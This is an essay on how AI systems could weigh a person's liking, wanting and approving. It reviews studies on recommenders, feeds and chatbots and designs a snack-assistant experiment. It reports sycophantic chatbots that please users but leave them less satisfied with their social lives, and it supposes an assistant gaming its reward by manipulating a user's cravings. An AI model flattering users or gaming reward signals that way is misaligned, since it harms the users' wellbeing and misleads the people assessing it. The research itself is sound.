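Anthropic takes a different approach with its model, Claude, by focusing on character. This leaves more to Claude's judgement when it weighs a request, a deeper goal and a person's wellbeing against each other. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude's character, and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the constitution explains the company's reasons as well as its intentions. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's focus on character with OpenAI's rules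 of action, and thinks the gap between the two has widened.

Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend different standards for different roles, and this is a small example.

Neither company gives its models a formula for weighing what a person asks for against what she would approve of or what would be good for her. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions, which settles many conflicts between a developer and a user, but not conflicts between two wishes of the same user, since both have the same authority. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles support, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

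When an AI relies on judgement, the result depends on which model is judging. OpenAI compared the public's rankings of answers with those of a model instructed to apply the Spec. The two mostly agreed when OpenAI used a GPT-5 model, but it warned that the rankings could depend on the model because the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation. Even the statement that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to different rankings. The ranking model's earlier training had also included human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from the kind of pooled preferences that written standards were supposed to replace.

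## Have any of the rules been tested, and what would a test need?

In November 2018, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah noted that Nandi's post suggests some rules for combining preferences but "doesn't test any of these rules on real problems". Nandi had already named a small test as the next step. Researchers would give people questionnaires, turn the answers into reward functions, combine them, train a reinforcement learner on the result and see whether it behaved as people wanted. No later study appears to have done this. (Krasheninnikov and colleagues did compare seven methods in a simulated kitchen, but they invented the preferences.)

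The nearest experiments mostly compare a system that serves one type of preference with a system that serves another.

### What people want to read and what they wish they wanted

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. The participants rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then trained models on the answers to predict each rating from a person's reactions to other posts.

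They then recruited 6,488 new people, recorded their reactions to 42 of the posts, and recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each person. Some got the article the actual-preference model predicted they would most want to read, some got the one the ideal-preference model predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random one. The actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. All ratings are out of 7.

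| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had chosen not to, so the ratings don't come only from people who were tempted to read it.

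Which recommendation was better depends on how much enjoyment counts relative to feeling better off. If a point of each counts equally, ideal preferences come out ahead by 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 points. If a point of enjoyment counts more than 1.42 times as much as a point of feeling better off, actual preferences come out ahead. To choose between them, the researchers would need an exchange rate, as Bob's robot did to choose his dessert.

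This is a large and careful experiment, but it compares two rules that each use only one type of preference. Khambatta and colleagues did not test a combination, though they could have used the same models to recommend articles that scored fairly well on both ratings. They also measured enjoyment only as an outcome, not as an input to a rule. And an ideal preference is closer to Frankfurt's desire about a desire than to approval, since someone might wish she wanted to read about pensions and still not disapprove of gossip.

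### Ranking tweets by engagement or by stated preference

In February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on, which is a rough measure of wanting. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The second question is the study's closest measure of approving, although someone could say yes just because a tweet was fun.

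Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets in the engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets also expressed much more anger. The ranking made people feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, so even the evidence about liking is mixed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed. However, the feed was bound to do well on users' judgements because the researchers chose its tweets using those same judgements. Nobody actually used the feed, so nobody knows whether a week of it would have left people more satisfied. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's engagement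 ranking had picked about half of it.

The third feed contained less hostility mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. To correct this bias, Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side. Their method is a simple tiered rule, like the repaired threshold rule, and one of the few such rules that have been tried on real people's answers. But the researchers based the second tier on their own view of what is good for society, not on another of the user's attitudes.

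Engagement is also a rough measure of wanting because people engage for different reasons. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in posts. For Democrats, the average correlation was 0.41 for posts they reposted and 0.25 for posts they liked, but −0.07 for posts they replied to. For Republicans, the figures were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. People may often reply in order to argue.

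X's algorithm has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so it may treat an argument as a sign that the user wants more posts like the one that started it. This would help explain why the values it promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values, while the values in posts from accounts they followed had a correlation of 0.30. The explanation is tentative because the data on users' own engagement contain only 961 events from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. Even so, anyone who tests a rule should decide in advance which actions count as evidence of what a user wants.

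### The chatbots people choose

Problems with a feed can appear within minutes, but some conflicts between preferences take weeks to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that readily agree with their users. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged their views. Of the participants, 54.6 percent said they would most like to continue talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

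In a separate trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those assigned a chatbot were supposed to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, but they ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with others.

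The two experiments don't show that people want a chatbot that is bad for them. They involved different people, so we don't know whether those who would choose the sycophantic chatbot are the ones it affects. The difference in satisfaction is also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had deliberately picked topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The trial also didn't measure whether people approved of having a chatbot that agreed with them, which someone would need to know to apply Nandi's rules.

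Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed liking and wanting in the same people. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions sound warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. To measure liking, they had participants rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was after each conversation. To measure wanting, they asked participants every week how sad they felt when the conversations ended.

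Liking and wanting the chatbot rose together for 45.2 percent of people and fell together for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent liked it more without wanting it more, and 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less. Some of these people are probably in the wrong group, since everyone was put in one of the four, even if their ratings hardly changed. The random assignment gives better evidence, with about one more person wanting the chatbot more while liking it less for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

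Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Still, the trial shows why a test of the rules should last for weeks. On a 100-point scale, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, so a rule that relied on first impressions would have overrated them. They also made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

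Kirk and colleagues did not measure approving, but they did ask people how helpful they found the chatbot, which is at least a judgement. The relationship-seeking versions had no clear advantage on this question.

### A test with an outside check

Satisfaction in hindsight has come closer to a real test than any other suggestion in Nandi's post. Liang and colleagues trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, and people regretted far fewer purchases with the second. Because the shoppers had assigned requirements, the researchers could also score each purchase without asking how the shopper felt. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who needed an 8K television and paid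 $1,250 when the cheapest one cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

Shoppers averaged −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, so they would have done better on average by buying nothing. With the other chatbot they averaged 0.43.

The study is less useful as a test of Nandi's rules because Liang and colleagues used one kind of rating at a time and never combined different kinds. Bob also has no assigned requirement, so his robot's performance can't be checked against a price or product label.

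### Why any yardstick favours some type

Researchers who test a rule need a measure of how well it did, but almost any measure is close to one of the preference types. Counting clicks favours wanting, measuring enjoyment favours liking, and asking Bob the next morning whether he is glad he ate the cake probably favours approving. Nandi recognised part of this problem, writing that the search for a more complete preference raises the question of "which preference gets to govern the others".

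Suppose researchers compare a robot that follows Bob's approval scores with one that adds up all three scores, and they judge both robots by how much Bob approves of the result. If his approval scores are accurate, the first robot can't do worse than the second. The choice of measure guarantees this, so the experiment wouldn't be evidence that following approval is the better rule.

The preferences used to judge a rule can also change during the study. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them one at random. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whatever they had chosen at first. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily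 conversations about personal matters also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans.

A rule can influence the scores it later receives. A robot that serves cake every evening may give Bob a stronger taste for cake, and he may then rate the robot higher than he would have at the start. Researchers can check for this by asking people beforehand what they would count as a good result, and by including a group whose robot chooses at random.

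Even a reflective answer can mislead. According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), people know the result of an intuitive decision, such as "those nachos are better", but often don't know how they reached it. Like the email study, this is a reason to ask Bob which evening he preferred but not why he preferred it. *Human bias in algorithm design* recommends that recommender systems combine clicks with stated preferences and other signs of people's psychological states, rather than rely on any one of them.

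Using several measures makes the results easier to interpret, even though none of them is neutral. If a rule does better on enjoyment, next-day satisfaction and whether people keep using the robot, its success is hard to attribute to a biased measure, whereas we learn very little if it does better only on the measure closest to the preference type it favours. Khambatta and colleagues got a split result, and the honest way to report one is to give all the measures and leave open how to weigh them against each other.

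### Predicting choices and endorsing results

Descriptive and normative rules need different tests. A descriptive rule has to predict people's choices, including in situations the researchers did not use to build it.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows how to run such a test. It compares two models of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. In one, people choose by total reward, and in the other by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The researchers divided 1,812 preferences into ten parts, used nine to set the scale of the rewards, and tested each model on the tenth, repeating this until they had used every part for testing. They scored the models with the same penalty developers use to fit reward models.

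The average penalty was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 percent for the choices people made. The gain is small, but the same method could compare liking alone, the sum of the three types and the threshold rule.

Researchers could also learn the rule from people's choices instead of proposing it in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for values such as efficiency and sustainability. Its method first learns how well each option serves each value, then finds a rule that fits the person's choices. For someone who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, the rule might be 2 × efficiency + sustainability. An option that scores 3 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability would get 7, and one that scores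 2 and 4 would get 8. Researchers could use liking, wanting and approving in place of these values.

However, Nandi's wanting scores come from choices, so wanting alone would have an unfair advantage in a descriptive test. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* warns about this problem with measures such as how hard someone will work for food. One alternative is to ask, "How much do you want to eat this right now?"

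A normative rule is good if people endorse what happens when an AI follows it. A rule can predict people's choices accurately and still fail this test. If Bob eats cake on nine evenings out of ten, a rule that always predicts cake is right 90 percent of the time. But if he regrets it on seven of those nine, a robot that always serves him cake is following a bad rule.

### A workable study

The study could use an assistant that picks evening snacks for people trying to change how they eat. Snacks are cheap, people can try them many times, and the three attitudes about them often conflict.

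Researchers can already measure two of the attitudes, wanting and liking, together. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, 131 volunteers received chocolate milk of different strengths and strokes on the forearm at different speeds. Some had first taken a drug that blocks dopamine or opioid receptors. The researchers recorded how much the volunteers said they wanted and liked each reward, how hard they squeezed a grip to get it, and how their facial muscles reacted. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, volunteers rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items, such as candles and batteries, before and after winning or losing them in a game.

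The snack study would add approving as the third preference type. Each participant could rate 40 snacks for all three types, answering the approval questions on a different day so that they don't just make their answers match. Participants would repeat some ratings to show how noisy the ratings are. The researchers would use 30 snacks to set the scales and fit any weights, then test the rule on the other ten. They should also hold back some kinds of situation for the test, such as a birthday or a cake that is already on the table, because a rule may work only in the setting where they fitted it.

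The researchers would publish the rules, including the exact scales and thresholds, before collecting any data, because rescaling Bob's scores changed which state the threshold rule picked. There are so many possible scales that someone who chose one after collecting the data could make almost any rule look good.

The candidates might be the minimum, the repaired threshold rule, the version that checks approving first, and a weighted sum. They would have to beat several simpler rules:

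- liking, wanting or approving alone
- the plain sum of the three
- a single overall rating of how much the person would like the assistant to serve the snack.

The last baseline is the most important, because it may make the types unnecessary. For a fair comparison, participants should give the overall rating as many times as they answer questions about the types, because three questions about different attitudes could beat one overall question just by being more numerous. If 60 percent of the variation in one rating is real and the rest is random noise, the real share rises to 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 82 percent, for the average of three such ratings.

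A test comparing two rules would have the assistant follow one rule on one evening and the other on another evening, in a random order and with the same snacks available. Participants wouldn't know which rule the assistant was following. They would rate their enjoyment while eating, say the next morning which evening had gone better, and decide a few weeks later which version of the assistant to keep. As in the news experiment, everyone would try the snack the assistant picked, whether or not they would have chosen it.

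A further step in Nandi's original plan is to train a reinforcement learner on the combined reward. A rule that chooses well from ten snacks may do badly when an AI can look for unusual ways to score highly. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, the immediate ratings kept rising during training while shoppers' real results got worse. Nandi expects using several measures to reduce this problem. A second stage could test this by giving the assistant more freedom, such as letting it decide when to mention snacks or where to put them. If it learned to leave cake on the table because this raised Bob's wanting score, that would be a fault the first stage couldn't reveal.

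### How many comparisons would it take?

Suppose participants prefer the evening with the combined rule 60 percent of the time. A study should be able to tell this from 50 percent, which is what we would expect if the two rules were equally good. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions. The required number of comparisons is about

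((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. If the true rate were 55 percent, the study would need about 783 comparisons.

These comparisons have to be independent, as they would be if 194 people made one each. Ten comparisons from one person provide less information than ten from different people, because someone who dislikes being told what to eat may dislike the same rule every time. If each person makes ten comparisons, and these have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the study would need 1.9 times as many comparisons in total, which means 37 people.

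A test also needs cases where the rules disagree. Five of the eight rules for Bob picked eating sugar, so his case can't distinguish between those five. If two rules pick different snacks on 40 percent of evenings, the researchers need about 485 evenings' worth of options to find 194 useful ones. They can identify those evenings before anyone eats, because they already have the scores. They should also report how often the rules agreed, since a rule that wins 60 percent of the disagreements may make little difference overall if the rules rarely disagree.

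Testing many rules raises the risk of a false positive. If eight useless rules are tested independently at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one appears to make a difference is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Dividing the 5 percent equally between the eight tests lowers that chance to about 5 percent, but each test then needs about 317 comparisons.

### Results that would count against the types

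The preference types might be nearly identical for ordinary choices. Suppose liking and approving correlate at 0.68 across snacks, and 30 percent of the variation in each rating is noise. Noise weakens correlations, and correcting for it gives 0.68/0.7, or about 0.97, which would leave little reason to measure both. The researchers would still have to check the few snacks where liking and approving disagreed, because rare but important conflicts can occur even when the overall correlation is high.

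The types could also be distinct but useless to an AI. If the overall rating predicted which evenings people endorsed as well as the best combination did, and took no more questions, a designer should ask only for the overall rating. This would be the most damaging result for Nandi's proposal. It would suggest that people already combine their attitudes well enough when asked what they want done, though it wouldn't refute the evidence that liking and wanting are separate in the brain.

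A third possibility is that the combined rules beat the single types but not the plain sum. That would support measuring the types but count against vetoes, thresholds and other more elaborate rules. If people with the same three scores often wanted different things, the three types would be missing something important, as one of Nandi's readers suspected.

Failing to find a difference would not establish any of these results. If 194 comparisons split evenly, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 43 to 57 percent. Narrowing that range to 47 to 53 percent would take about 1,070 comparisons. The researchers should also decide beforehand on the smallest benefit that would justify asking people three kinds of question.
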